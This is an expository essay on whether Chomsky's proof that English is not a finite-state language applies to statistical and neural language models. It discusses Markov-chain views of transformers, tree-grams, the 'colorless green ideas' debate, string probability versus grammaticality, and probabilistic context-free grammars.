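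The state-by-state version is a bad description of English because it is repetitive. A clause follows much the same rules wherever it occurs, but the machine needs a separate copy of those rules for every list of unfinished dependencies, while a recursive grammar needs only one.

In *Why It Might Pay To Assume That Languages Are Infinite*, the computer scientist Walter Savitch turned Chomsky's remark about simplicity into a theorem. He calls a finite language "essentially infinite" if it can be described more briefly as the beginning of an infinite language. Up to the length of the finite language's longest string, the two languages must contain exactly the same strings, so the grammar can't save space by allowing everything. For example, a two-state machine generates all strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s. If strings are limited to n symbols, the machine also has to count their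 length and needs at least n + 1 states.

Whether this saving exists depends on the kind of grammar. Savitch considers mirror-image strings with a marker in the middle and a limit on their length. Once the limit is high enough, a context-free grammar that ignores it is smaller than one that enforces it, but ignoring the limit never makes a finite-state machine smaller. Assuming that such nesting is unlimited therefore helps only a linguist who allows context-free grammars. Savitch cautions that the theorem concerns toy languages, and that treating a language as infinite may be a good method without being true of the language.

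Kornai later made a similar point about loops in *Resolving the Infinitude Controversy* (2014), using a grammar that tosses a coin before each word. One outcome adds "great-", and the other ends the sentence with "grandfather was a true pioneer". This takes two states. A grammar that stops at eight "great-"s leaves out only about one in 500 of the sentences this produces, but it needs at least ten states because it has to count. Kornai's earlier parsimony argument chose the smallest class of languages that fits the evidence. This example shows that the smallest class need not contain the shortest grammar, so a linguist who wants a short grammar has a reason to leave out the limit even if no speaker ever goes past it.

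### Language models as Markov chains

Size matters even more to a learner, who has to get the whole grammar from experience. Miller and Chomsky made this argument against n-gram models in *Finitary Models of Language Users*. To reduce their figure of 10⁴⁵ contexts, they replaced words with grammatical categories and assumed that only about four categories can follow at any point. That still leaves 4¹⁵, or about a billion, probabilities to learn in a childhood of only about 10⁸ seconds.

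The same calculation gives much larger numbers for today's language models. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a context window of 1,024 tokens. Its next-token probabilities depend only on the text in the window, so it is formally an n-gram model over tokens, with n equal to 1,025. There are about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ ways to fill its window.

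Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues work out this equivalence in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) for any model that predicts the next token from a limited window. Each possible text in the window is a state. To move to the next state, the model adds a token and, if the window is full, drops the oldest one. They demonstrated this on a small transformer with a vocabulary of two digits and a window of three tokens. It had only 14 states (two texts of one digit, four of two digits and eight of three), so they could run the model on each one and write out the complete table of transitions.

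Chomsky's theorem therefore applies to GPT-2. A network like this gives every string of tokens some probability, so it rules no string out. To define the language it generates, we have to choose a cutoff and include only strings in which every token's probability is above it. Whatever the cutoff, that language is finite-state, so it can't be the set of all English sentences if nesting in English has no limit.

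The same is true of every physical computer. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 137 billion bits, so it has a finite number of possible states, roughly 10 to the power of 41 billion. No finite-state machine can recognise all correctly nested strings of brackets, yet programmers use laptops to check the brackets in their code. The checking program works for any nesting that fits in memory, and its instructions set no maximum depth. The brain is also finite, as Kornai's first estimate assumes, so if the theorem showed that GPT-2 can't have learned English, it would show the same about every English speaker.

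The theorem puts a trigram model, GPT-2, a laptop and a human brain in the same class, so it doesn't capture the important differences between them. One difference is how large a description each one needs. GPT-2's largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. A table with one probability for each pair of tokens would need more numbers than that, 2.5 billion, but GPT-2 uses its parameters to compute probabilities for all 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible full context windows.

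Miller and Chomsky's argument from size fails here because it assumes that a learner must estimate each probability separately, from repeated examples of the same context. Zekri and colleagues calculate that GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, corresponds to a Markov chain with about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions, although its training text had only 5 × 10¹¹ tokens. Under Miller and Chomsky's 1963 assumption, GPT-3 could have learned almost nothing from that text. It writes fluent English because it shares parameters between contexts, so training on text in one context changes its predictions in many others.

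A transformer can also be much smaller than any finite-state machine for the same language. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves this for a simplified transformer in which each position attends to just one other. With limited numerical precision, such transformers can recognise only some of the finite-state languages, but for some of those, any finite-state machine must be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. The proof builds transformers that count up to 2 to the power of 2ᴺ, a number with 309 digits when N is 10, while their size grows only as a polynomial in N.

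These are specially constructed languages, and the theorem doesn't show that training would find the small transformer, or that English is similar. But it does refute the idea that a device must be unwieldy because the equivalent finite-state machine is. However, these small transformers are much harder to inspect than a finite-state machine written out state by state. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that even checking whether such a transformer accepts any string at all is intractable in general.

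### Tree-grams: n-gram models without a table

*What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an n-gram model can perform without a table. It introduces "tree-grams", which predict the next token from a fixed window of at most 31 earlier tokens. A tree-gram turns each token into a list of numbers and combines neighbouring lists, layer by layer, into a summary of the whole window. It then passes this information back down to the last position, where it computes the next token's probabilities. The number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the window's length.

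The main experiments used 529 million tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by a language model, with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Counts soon become unreliable on this text because, by n = 8, 60 per cent of the n-grams occur only once. Another method finds the longest part of the context that occurs in the training text and counts what came next. It improved up to n = 4 and then got worse when combined with the frequencies of single tokens.

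Tree-grams kept improving up to n = 32, the largest value tested. Up to about n = 8, they matched the best available estimate of how well any model can predict the next token from that much context. At n = 32, they beat the strongest of three earlier table-compression methods by 0.95 nats per token, so they gave the correct token about 2.6 times as much probability on a geometric average. The largest tree-gram for this vocabulary had 139.5 million parameters, whereas a full table for 31 tokens of context would need about 10¹²¹ rows.

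Das and colleagues trained transformers with one to twelve layers, matched to the tree-grams in parameters, context and number of training steps. The tree-grams did better than the shallow transformers up to about n = 8, but fell behind the deep ones after that. The gap may be partly due to training methods, which researchers have spent many years refining for transformers but not for tree-grams.

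The trees in these models combine tokens by position, whether or not the tokens form a phrase, so they do not represent the phrase structure of English. Seven tree shapes reached nearly the same overall loss. When a tree-gram had 36,720 shapes available, it came to rely on a small number of them, but two training runs with different random starting points had no shapes in common among their top 100.

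Tree-grams also lack recursion. The numbers that control each merge depend on its layer and position, so the model doesn't have to treat a clause inside another clause the same way as the outer one. Tree-grams have a fixed window, but they are compact and can predict contexts they have never seen, so compactness alone doesn't show that a learner has found a recursive rule.

### Nesting deeper than the training data

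Behavior at a new depth is a better sign. Suppose a learner has seen brackets nested up to three levels. The fifteen-state machine and the three-rule grammar agree on every string up to that depth, so the data can't distinguish between them. They differ once a string has four levels. The machine has no state for a fourth open bracket and would need sixteen more states to handle it. The grammar already covers the fourth level, because the rule for the outer brackets also applies to the inner ones.

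This repeats Miller and Chomsky's comparison of the two devices, which applies to any learner, finite or not. Chomsky's argument against statistical models is strongest here, because a model that learns each depth of embedding separately needs new data for each one, and ordinary text has almost no examples beyond a depth of about three. A learner with a recursive rule can extend what it learned from shallow sentences to deeper ones, as a reader with a pencil does.

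The context window rarely explains why a model fails on nested sentences. A sentence from the repaired proof needs three more words for each extra level of nesting, so GPT-2's window fits about 340 levels if each word is one token. If a model with that window fails at the fourth level, the cause must be in what it has learned or how it computes, and Chomsky's theorem doesn't predict the failure. The same goes for people, whose brains have far more states than they need to track four unfinished clauses.

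Success at a new depth is good evidence for a recursive rule, but it can't prove that the rule has no limit. A finite-state machine built for ten levels also passes a test at four, and only a test beyond ten levels could distinguish it from an unlimited grammar. Whatever depth the testers reach, a finite-state machine with a slightly higher limit would give the same answers.

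## Chomsky's separate arguments against probability and word counts

Chomsky's best-known objection to statistical models of language concerns the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously," which has no nesting and which a finite-state grammar can easily generate. He later objected to the idea of a sentence's probability, and to how many parameters a child would have to learn. People often confuse these objections with the proof that English is not a finite-state language, but they have different premises, and the proof can hold even if all of the objections fail.

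### Colorless green ideas

In *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with its reversal, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless." Both are nonsense, but English speakers recognise only the first as grammatical. They read the first aloud with normal intonation and the second like a list of unrelated words, and they remember the first more easily. Chomsky thought it fair to assume that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English. He inferred that any statistical model would rule out both as equally "remote" from English. His second example was "I saw a fragile". A speaker may never have encountered "whale" or "of" after these words, but knows at once that only "whale" can follow them.

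The inference also needs the premise that a statistical model gives every unseen sequence the same probability, zero. Pereira (2000) points out in *Formal grammar and information theory* that Chomsky never stated this premise. It is true of the simplest estimation method, which sets an event's probability to its relative frequency in the training text. But that method fits the peculiarities of the text too closely. An alternative due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, published in 1953, before Chomsky wrote, reserves some probability for events nobody has yet observed. Statisticians call this smoothing.

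The crudest kind of smoothing adds one to every count. Suppose that "fragile" occurs 1,000 times in a text with a vocabulary of 9,000 words, and that neither "whale" nor "of" ever comes next. By relative frequency, both have a probability of 0/1,000. Adding one to the count of each of the 9,000 possible next words raises the total to 10,000, so "whale" and "of" both have a probability of 1/10,000, which is no longer zero but is still the same for both words.

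Word classes can break such ties. Suppose a model sorts words into adjectives, nouns, verbs and adverbs. It multiplies the probability of each class, given the class before it, by the probability of the word within its class. Chomsky's two strings contain the same words, so the probabilities of words within classes cancel when the strings are compared. If a string is as likely to begin with an adjective as with an adverb, the strings can differ only in the probabilities of moving from one class to the next. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

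| Steps in the sentence | Probability | Steps in the reversal | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| adjective → adjective | 0.1 | adverb → verb | 0.2 |
| adjective → noun | 0.6 | verb → noun | 0.05 |
| noun → verb | 0.2 | noun → adjective | 0.01 |
| verb → adverb | 0.1 | adjective → adjective | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.0012 | Product | 0.00001 |

The sentence comes out 120 times as probable as its reversal, even if no two of its words have ever occurred together.

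Pereira tested a model of this kind on the real strings. It had 16 classes, and the probability of the next word y after the current word x was

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) × p(y | c),

where the sum runs over the classes c. Nobody told the model which words were nouns. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusted both sets of probabilities to fit newspaper text, and the classes emerged from that. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a table of word pairs would need 100 million entries, while this model needs about 320,000 numbers. It made "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" about 200,000 times as probable as the reversal. Each string has only four steps from one word to the next, so an average advantage of about 21 to 1 per step is enough to produce that ratio.

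Chomsky's sentence has been famous since 1957, so it could have appeared in the newspapers. To rule this out, Norvig repeated the experiment in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* with books published between 1800 and 1954. His model was cruder, with simple smoothing and no word classes, but it still made the sentence about 10,000 times as probable as its reversal. Norvig also notes that every two-word part had already occurred in print, so Chomsky's factual assumption was wrong as well. The linguists Sprouse et al. concede that the argument fails for these two strings. Using three-word sequences, they found the sentence only about 38 times as probable as its reversal. The size of the difference evidently depends a great deal on the model, but the sentence was more probable than its reversal each time.

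Chomsky had considered word classes in a footnote. He objected that speakers can produce new sequences of classes, such as a longer run of adjectives before "house" than anyone has used. This is a problem for a model that counts whole sequences of classes. In the model in the table, each extra adjective multiplies the probability by 0.1, so a run of any length has a nonzero probability.

People also generalise beyond the word pairs they have encountered. *Colorless Green Ideas Sleep Furiously Revisited* (Reali, Dale and Christiansen, 2005) reports that learners of an artificial grammar could recognise grammatical sequences even when the adjacent pairs in them had never occurred in training. Chomsky was therefore right that speakers must do more than count pairs, but he wrongly assumed that a statistical model can only count pairs.

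Pereira's model predicts each word from the one before, so it is a finite-state model and Chomsky's proof about nesting applies to it. A model can therefore pass the "colorless green ideas" test and still be the kind of device that the proof rules out.

### The dispute with Quine

In 1969 Chomsky called the idea that a sentence has a probability "an entirely useless one", however one interprets it. Norvig thinks this repeats the old mistake of assuming that every new sentence has a probability of zero. If that were true, nobody could produce a new sentence, yet people do so all the time. Smoothing removes the contradiction by giving unseen sentences a probability above zero.

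The remark came in a criticism of the philosopher W. V. Quine, who had described a language as a network of sentences linked to one another and to stimuli by conditioning. On this view, knowing a language means having certain dispositions to verbal behaviour. Chomsky presumed that one could represent these dispositions as probabilities of utterances in particular circumstances. He objected that the probability of his producing a given English sentence was empirically indistinguishable from that of his producing a given Japanese one.

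Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, was puzzled that Chomsky had mentioned circumstances and then ignored them. Quine replied that solubility in water would be a useless notion if it meant the probability of dissolving whether or not there was any water. The dispositions he had in mind were mostly responses to a question, such as whether a speaker who is offered a sentence agrees, disagrees, hesitates or finds it bizarre. An English speaker who knows no Japanese will respond very differently to Chomsky's two sentences, however rarely he would say either unprompted.

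A further reply, which doesn't depend on circumstances, is that a language model computes a sentence's probability from its parts, so the whole sentence need not have occurred before. The model might give one twenty-word sentence a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and another 10⁻⁶⁰. Nobody could measure either figure by listening to a speaker for a lifetime, but the first is still 10³⁰ times the second. Chomsky's comparison of English with Japanese is an argument against probabilities that one can find only by counting whole sentences.

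Chomsky may have been objecting only to learners with no theory of induction, meaning no account of how to get from the sentences they have encountered to those they haven't. Hao (2025) argues for this reading in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*. Chomsky complained that on Quine's theory a language could contain only sentences a person had already encountered. Hao extends the reading to the claim about "colorless green ideas", taking it to mean that a probability model can't capture grammatical contrasts unless it has some way to generalise. Hao agrees that the claim of equal remoteness is false as written, but sees no real disagreement, because every language model embodies some theory of induction.

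This fits the 1969 passage well but *Syntactic Structures* less well, since Chomsky wrote there of "any statistical model" and concluded that probabilistic models give "no particular insight" into some basic problems of syntax. In the footnote about word classes, though, he did not rule out a more elaborate relation between statistics and syntax, but said that every proposal he knew of had obvious flaws.

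If Hao is right, Chomsky's demand was reasonable, and even Pereira's 16-class model meets it in a small way. The useful question is then how a particular learner generalises. A model may generalise from familiar adjectives to new ones but still fail to generalise from two levels of nesting to three.

### A billion parameters in a childhood

*Finitary Models of Language Users* makes a similar assumption about learning when it argues that no child could learn a billion probabilities in 10⁸ seconds. The child would have to learn ten a second for just over three years without sleep.

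Norvig replies that nobody proposes that children learn the values one at a time. A learner can set huge numbers of near-zero probabilities together by smoothing, and keep adjusting the larger ones as evidence comes in. In the "fragile" example, one rule gave a probability to every word that had never followed "fragile". A model with word classes generalizes more, because each adjective–noun pair in its data can raise the probability of thousands of others. Norvig also doesn't find the number of values absurd, since adult speakers know a vast number of small facts about usage, such as that an important football match is "the big game" and not "the large game".

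So dividing parameters by seconds doesn't give a minimum learning time. A learner still needs enough data, though. Pereira explains that, for a fixed amount of training text, a more complex class of models tends to do worse on new text than on the text it was fitted to. More text narrows the gap. But the number of parameters can be a misleading measure of complexity, because other restrictions on the learner may rule out most combinations of their values. Repairing the argument would require choosing a particular kind of learner and showing that children hear too little for it to succeed. Miller and Chomsky did this only for a learner that treats every context separately.

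### Why probability still isn't grammaticality

Another claim Chomsky made in the same passage has held up better. He wrote that if we rank all strings of a given length by how closely they statistically approximate English, grammatical and ungrammatical strings will be "scattered throughout the list".

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, tested this on five collections of English sentences with two language models, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B. They pooled the grammatical and ungrammatical strings and tried several ways of scoring them. The two groups' scores overlapped heavily, and even the best score ranked a random grammatical string above a random ungrammatical one only about three times in four. Chance would give one in two, so Chomsky went too far in saying that there was "no particular relation" between a string's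 probability and its grammaticality.

The same models did better on minimal pairs, in which the two strings differ by a single error and mean nearly the same thing. They gave the grammatical version the higher probability about 80 per cent of the time. Hu and colleagues explain the difference by treating a string's probability as the product of how likely anyone is to want to express that message and how likely they are to make an error in expressing it. Comparing two versions of one message holds the first factor constant.

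An error can be more probable than a correct sentence. Suppose people mention one moon emerging 1,000 times as often as several moons emerging, and drop the final "s" of "emerges" once in 100 times. Then "The moon emerge" will occur about ten times as often as "The moons emerge", even though every speaker knows the rule. GPT-2 also gives "The moon emerge" the higher probability. Because this reflects the fact that Earth has only one moon, it is very little evidence about whether GPT-2 has learned agreement.

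Some critics, including Leivada and colleagues, argue that if probability revealed grammaticality, all grammatical strings would be above some probability cutoff and all ungrammatical ones below it. No such cutoff can exist if English has infinitely many sentences and the model gives every string a nonzero probability. If an ungrammatical string has a probability of one in a billion, at most a billion strings can be at least that probable, because probabilities add up to at most one. Infinitely many grammatical sentences must therefore be less probable than the ungrammatical string. The critics are right that raw probability doesn't sort strings into two sets, but the same would be true of the probabilities of what a speaker says, even if the speaker had a perfect grammar and only occasionally made a slip of the tongue.

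Two obvious corrections to a sentence's probability are for its length and for the frequency of its words. Long sentences have low probabilities because more numbers are multiplied together. Word frequency can be just as misleading, as Chomsky's example of "I saw a fragile whale" and "I saw a fragile of" shows. Suppose a model with word classes gives nouns a probability of 0.6 after "I saw a fragile", and prepositions 0.001. If "whale" makes up one in 10,000 nouns and "of" one in four prepositions, the probabilities are 0.00006 for "whale" and 0.00025 for "of". The ungrammatical word gets the higher probability because it is so common. Dividing each probability by the word's overall frequency puts the two in the right order. If "whale" makes up 0.00002 of all words and "of" 0.03, then "whale" is three times as probable here as it usually is, and "of" is only 1/120 as probable.

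One standard score, SLOR (the syntactic log-odds ratio), makes both corrections for a whole sentence S:

SLOR(S) = (log Pₘ(S) − log Pᵤ(S)) / |S|.

Pₘ is the probability from the model, Pᵤ is the product of the words' separate frequencies, and |S| is the length. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews experiments that compare such scores with human judgements. In 2017, Lau and colleagues, including Lappin, asked people to rate sentences in several languages. Machine translation into another language and back had made many of the sentences slightly odd. Raw probabilities correlated reasonably well with the ratings only after correction. The best model, a recurrent neural network, reached a correlation of 0.53, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With a score that corrects only for length, two transformers that use the words on both sides of each position had reached between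 0.70 and 0.74 by 2020.

In a 2026 study, Jang and colleagues tested newer models that accept both text and images, using sentences published after the models' training. The open models' corrected probabilities correlated with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.79, and the correlations were generally highest when there was no accompanying image. Jang and colleagues also asked the models to rate the sentences directly. Most models' ratings correlated even more strongly with human ratings, at up to 0.89. LLaVA-1.5's ratings correlated at only 0.39, although its probabilities matched human ratings about as well as the other models' did. Lappin attributes this to LLaVA-1.5 not having been trained to follow prompts. A model's answer to a question about a sentence can therefore be a poor guide to the information in its probabilities.

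These ratings measure acceptability, meaning how natural a sentence seems to a speaker. Grammaticality is a theoretical property that nobody observes directly, and the two can differ. Lappin describes an experiment in which people's ratings moved towards the middle of the scale when a passage of text, even an irrelevant one, came before the sentence. An irrelevant passage presumably doesn't change whether the next sentence is grammatical. A score that matched human ratings perfectly would also give a very low value to "William whom William whom William succeeded succeeded succeeded William," which must be grammatical for Chomsky's repaired proof to work.

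A model might also represent grammaticality internally even if its output probabilities don't make this obvious. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for such a representation in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. A model turns each sentence into a long list of numbers. Li and Kim averaged the lists for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately, then used the difference between the two averages to classify new sentences. When the averages came from examples in linguistics papers and a textbook, the method worked on 13 to 94 per cent of 67 tests of English grammar, depending on the model, and larger models generally did better.

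Li and Kim checked whether their method was just detecting improbable strings by taking new averages from unusually improbable grammatical sentences and unusually probable ungrammatical ones. A method that relied on probability should have fallen to chance, but average accuracy dropped by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. The method separated grammar from meaning less clearly, since averages from grammatical contrasts also worked on about 11 per cent of tests of properties such as plausibility and truth, compared with 56 per cent of tests of grammar. Li and Kim conclude that the difference they measured mixes grammaticality with general acceptability, though grammaticality is the larger part.

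## Statistical models that contain recursive rules

Chomsky's proof that English is not a finite-state language concerns a device's memory, not its use of probability. Chomsky and Miller separated the two in 1958, in a passage that Kornai quotes, when they described a finite Markov process as a finite-state generator "supplemented by probability distributions for the choices available in each state". Adding probabilities to a context-free grammar in the same way produces a statistical model that handles unlimited nesting.

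### The smallest example

A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) is a context-free grammar with a probability on each rule. The probabilities of the rules that rewrite the same category add up to one. To replace a category, a program picks one of its rules at random, according to their probabilities. The probability of a derivation is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the probability of a sentence is the sum of the probabilities of its derivations.

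Two rules are enough for the language aⁿbⁿ:

- S → aSb, with probability p
- S → ab, with probability 1 − p

Generating the string aaabbb uses the first rule twice and the second once, so its probability is p²(1 − p). In general, aⁿbⁿ has probability pⁿ⁻¹(1 − p). If p is 1/2, then ab has probability 1/2, aabb 1/4, aaabbb 1/8 and so on. These probabilities add up to one, so unbalanced strings like aab have probability zero. The rules allow nesting to any depth, and twenty a's followed by twenty b's has a probability of about one in a million.

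This grammar therefore generates exactly the strings that no finite-state machine can, and it is as statistical as any n-gram model. Someone who already has the rules can estimate p from data. Suppose that 1,000 strings contain 2,000 a's in total. Each string uses the second rule once, which accounts for 1,000 of the a's, and the rest must come from the first rule, so the estimate of p is 1/2. (Finding the rules is a harder problem.)

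### An n-gram model of the same strings

*Precise n-gram Probabilities from Stochastic Context-free Grammars* (Stolcke and Segal, 1994) showed how to compute an n-gram model from a PCFG. The probability that a word follows a context is the expected number of times per sentence that the word follows the context, divided by the expected number of times per sentence that the context occurs.

With p = 1/2, the average string has two a's and two b's. On average, another a follows one of the a's and a b follows the other, so the bigram model gives a and b a probability of 1/2 each after an a. After a b, it gives 1/2 to another b and 1/2 to the end of the string. In the model's output, the number of a's is independent of the number of b's, so the two match with probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. The other two thirds of the output consists of strings like aab and abbb. More data would not help,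 because these are already the exact probabilities for pairs of letters.

A higher-order model does better, as the same calculation shows.

| Order of the model (n) | Depths it always balances | Balanced share of its output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | none | 1/3 |
| 4 or 5 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 to 2 | 5/6 |
| 10 or 11 | 1 to 4 | 23/24 |
| 20 or 21 | 1 to 9 | 767/768 |

A four-gram model predicts each symbol from the previous three, counting a marker for the start of the string as a symbol. It can distinguish "start, a, b", after which the string must end, from "a, a, b", after which there must be another b. Every two extra symbols of context let the model handle one more level of nesting, but only a third of the deeper strings it generates are balanced, however long its context is.

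This matters more when deep nesting is common. With p = 1/2, only one string in sixteen has more than four levels, so a ten-gram model rarely produces an unbalanced string. With p = 0.9, about two thirds of the strings are that deep, and 62 per cent of the model's output is unbalanced.

In 1956, Chomsky granted that the output of n-gram models looks more like English as n increases, because more of it comes straight from the sample. But he argued that the models would also exclude more grammatical sentences while still allowing vast numbers of ungrammatical strings. He is right about the ungrammatical strings in this example, since infinitely many unbalanced strings have nonzero probability for every n. However, their total probability approaches zero as n increases, so the models do get closer to the grammar in one reasonable sense.

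The n-gram model again excludes grammatical sentences because its probabilities are estimated without smoothing. The exact n-gram probabilities never exclude a balanced string. But if the deepest string in a finite sample has ten levels, an unsmoothed thirty-gram model can only repeat strings from the sample, so it gives the string with eleven levels a probability of zero. A PCFG with the two rules above and p = 1/2 gives that string a probability of 1/2,048, whether or not it was in the sample.

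### Probabilities in a grammar of English

A grammar that covers real English text needs probabilities to pick out the natural readings of ambiguous sentences, a problem unrelated to nesting. *Probability and Statistics in Computational Linguistics* compares "I saw the boat with the telescope" and "I saw the policeman with the rifle". Most people take the telescope to be the instrument of seeing but assume that the policeman has the rifle. The grammar has to allow both readings of each sentence, because the telescope could be on the boat and the rifle could have a viewing scope.

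The simplest kind of PCFG, whose rules mention only general categories such as noun phrase and prepositional phrase, cannot get both sentences right. It allows the same two structures for each sentence, and whichever structure is more probable for one is also more probable for the other. Stolcke and Segal acknowledge the underlying problem, that the probability of each rule in a PCFG doesn't depend on what surrounds it. They note that more specific categories, based partly on meaning, can reduce the problem. This weakness of PCFGs as models of English is different from the one in Chomsky's proof.

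PCFGs also avoid the huge tables that n-gram models need. For a toy language of five words, Stolcke and Segal count 155 free parameters in a trigram model and four in their PCFG. The comparison slightly favors the PCFG because, as they point out, somebody had to choose its rules first.

Their practical test was a speech recogniser for questions about restaurants in Berkeley. Its hand-written grammar of 1,200 rules could analyse only 60 per cent of the 2,500 training sentences. The recogniser got 35.1 per cent of words wrong with bigrams counted from those sentences and 35.3 per cent with bigrams computed from the grammar. Combining the two reduced the errors to 33.5 per cent. Stolcke and Segal were not surprised that such an incomplete grammar did so well, because bigrams computed from a grammar allow sentences that the grammar itself rejects. In the aⁿbⁿ example this means wrongly accepting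 strings with unequal numbers of a's and b's, but here it let the recogniser accept sentences that the grammar had missed.

A recursive model doesn't necessarily predict text better than a non-recursive one. *Bayesian Grammar Induction for Language Modeling* reports that a program that learned PCFGs beat n-gram models on both of the artificial languages that a PCFG had generated, but that researchers had had little success in making grammars competitive with n-grams on larger problems. That lack of success is what one would expect if deep centre-embedding is as rare as Karlsson found, since a model that can't handle it would still predict ordinary text almost as well.

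### The step from Markov models to all statistical models

People who cite Chomsky's proof against today's language models often reason roughly as follows:

1. Markov models are statistical models of language.
2. No Markov model can generate all the sentences of English and nothing else.
3. Neural language models are statistical models of language.
4. Therefore, no neural language model can generate all the sentences of English and nothing else.

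The conclusion doesn't follow, even if all three premises are true. Premises 1 and 2 show that some statistical models fail, but the conclusion requires that all of them fail. The PCFG for aⁿbⁿ is a counterexample to the claim that all statistical models fail at nesting, because it is statistical and generates exactly the right strings.

Changing premise 3 to "neural language models are finite-state Markov models" makes the argument valid, and the new premise is true of any model with a fixed context window. But the argument then no longer depends on the models being statistical, and it also applies to laptops and human brains.

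Linguists have made similar predictions about later models. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) collects several. In 2011, Berwick and colleagues doubted that recurrent neural networks could ever be much more powerful than bigram models, although a recurrent network carries a summary of all the earlier words and a bigram model uses only the last one. In 2015, Everaert and colleagues argued that statistical methods could not distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" unless someone built in the relevant formal structure.

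In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Norvig objects to the same step. He accepts Chomsky's criticism of Markov chains but denies that it applies to probabilistic models in general, citing probabilistic context-free grammars, which do not have the restrictions of finite-state machines. He adds that a deterministic model is a probabilistic model in which every probability is 0 or 1, so probabilistic models as a class could be too expressive but not too limited.

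Norvig's point is not quite right if the probabilities belong to rules. In the grammar for aⁿbⁿ, setting the recursive rule's probability p to 0 leaves only the string ab, and setting it to 1 means that no derivation ever ends. But if every rule of a grammar has a nonzero probability, then a string has a nonzero probability exactly when the grammar generates it, so adding the probabilities excludes none of its sentences.

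In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), their reply to 25 commentaries on their article, Futrell and Mahowald trace many of the objections to an argument they call the "String Statistics Strawman". As they state it, the argument is that (1) language is a generative system that builds sentences from structural representations, (2) language models, like Markov models, are statistical models trained on surface strings, and (3) Chomsky showed in 1957 that surface statistics are not enough to characterise such a system, so (4) language models do not model language.

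This version concerns the learner's data rather than its memory. Its third premise comes from "colorless green ideas" rather than the proof about nesting. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system trained on strings can represent more than strings. People learn to speak from sounds, but nobody concludes that they can represent only patterns of sound.

The phrase "surface statistics" is also ambiguous, since it can mean counts of neighbouring words or anything a learner could work out from strings. Chomsky was right that counts of neighbouring words are not enough, but he never showed this for the broader sense. Probabilities can also be added to grammars more complex than a PCFG, including, as Futrell and Mahowald note, Minimalist Grammars, a formal version of Chomsky's later theory.

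### When every string is possible

Neural language models usually give every string a nonzero probability, so a one-state machine can generate all the strings they allow. But recursion can still show up in the probabilities they assign to those strings.

Suppose that a model uses the PCFG for aⁿbⁿ 99 per cent of the time and the bigram model the rest of the time. It can then produce any run of a's followed by a run of b's. A small finite-state machine can generate all these strings, but no finite-state Markov model can reproduce their probabilities. After the last a, the mixed model gives a probability of at least 99 per cent to the matching number of b's. A single state in a finite-state Markov model can make only one number of b's that probable, so the Markov model would need a new state for every number.

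According to Kornai, Clarence Ellis proved in 1969 that there are cases of this kind. Kornai sees this as a criticism of Chomsky and Miller, who studied the sets of strings and treated the probabilities as secondary. Ellis's result also means that one can't tell whether a neural network handles nesting just from which strings it allows.

### A model of the output and a model of the speaker

Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) put the opposing case most bluntly in *Large language models are not about natural language*, one of the 25 commentaries. They describe language models as probabilistic models of "flattened" strings of words, and trace them back to Markov's analysis of vowels and consonants in *Eugene Onegin*. The human mind, they argue, instead has a recursive function that builds hierarchical structures of thought. They conclude that a language model may quack like a duck, but "in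 its current probabilistic form, it can never be one".

If the conclusion depends on the word "probabilistic", the two-rule PCFG refutes it. Futrell and Mahowald reply that the conclusion could be false even if the whole description is true, because a probabilistic model trained on strings could learn a recursive system.

But Bolhuis and colleagues have a better argument, which holds even if probability and recursion are compatible. They are interested in the structures that determine what a sentence means, some of which a person may never express. A model of what people say could match their sentences perfectly without containing those structures.

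The aⁿbⁿ language illustrates this. A program could pick a number n, with probability 1/2 for 1, 1/4 for 2 and so on, and then print n a's followed by n b's. It would produce each string with the same probability as the PCFG with p = 1/2. The PCFG nests pairs of letters inside one another, while the program only counts, but no amount of output would show which of them produced it.

In other cases the predictions eventually differ, as they do between the fifteen-state bracket machine and the three-rule grammar at the fourth level of nesting. Norvig concedes that even two accounts with identical predictions, such as a formula and a table of its values, can differ in how much they help us understand.

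The objection is serious, but it doesn't count against using probabilities, because whether a model describes the system behind the sentences is separate from whether it is statistical. A program that prints ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on in order uses no probabilities and builds no nested phrases, whereas the PCFG uses probabilities and gives every string a nested structure.

Norvig understands Chomsky to deny that probability has any place in the system of recursive rules. On this account, a speaker starts with a meaning, builds a tree and turns it into words, without consulting a table of which word is likely to come next. Norvig replies that the account leaves out the listener, who gets a noisy and ambiguous signal and has to work out what the speaker most likely meant.

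The computational linguist Steven Abney goes further and argues that children's grammars are themselves probabilistic. The relative frequencies of different structures in children's speech seem to shift over months, whereas learning a rule all at once should change a child's speech abruptly. Abney suggests that an old rule and its replacement coexist for a while, and that the probability of using the old one gradually falls to zero. A defender of non-probabilistic grammar could answer that the child already has the new rule but doesn't yet apply it reliably. The evidence therefore isn't decisive, but it does show that probabilities can be part of a theory of the speaker, not just a summary of what the speaker says.

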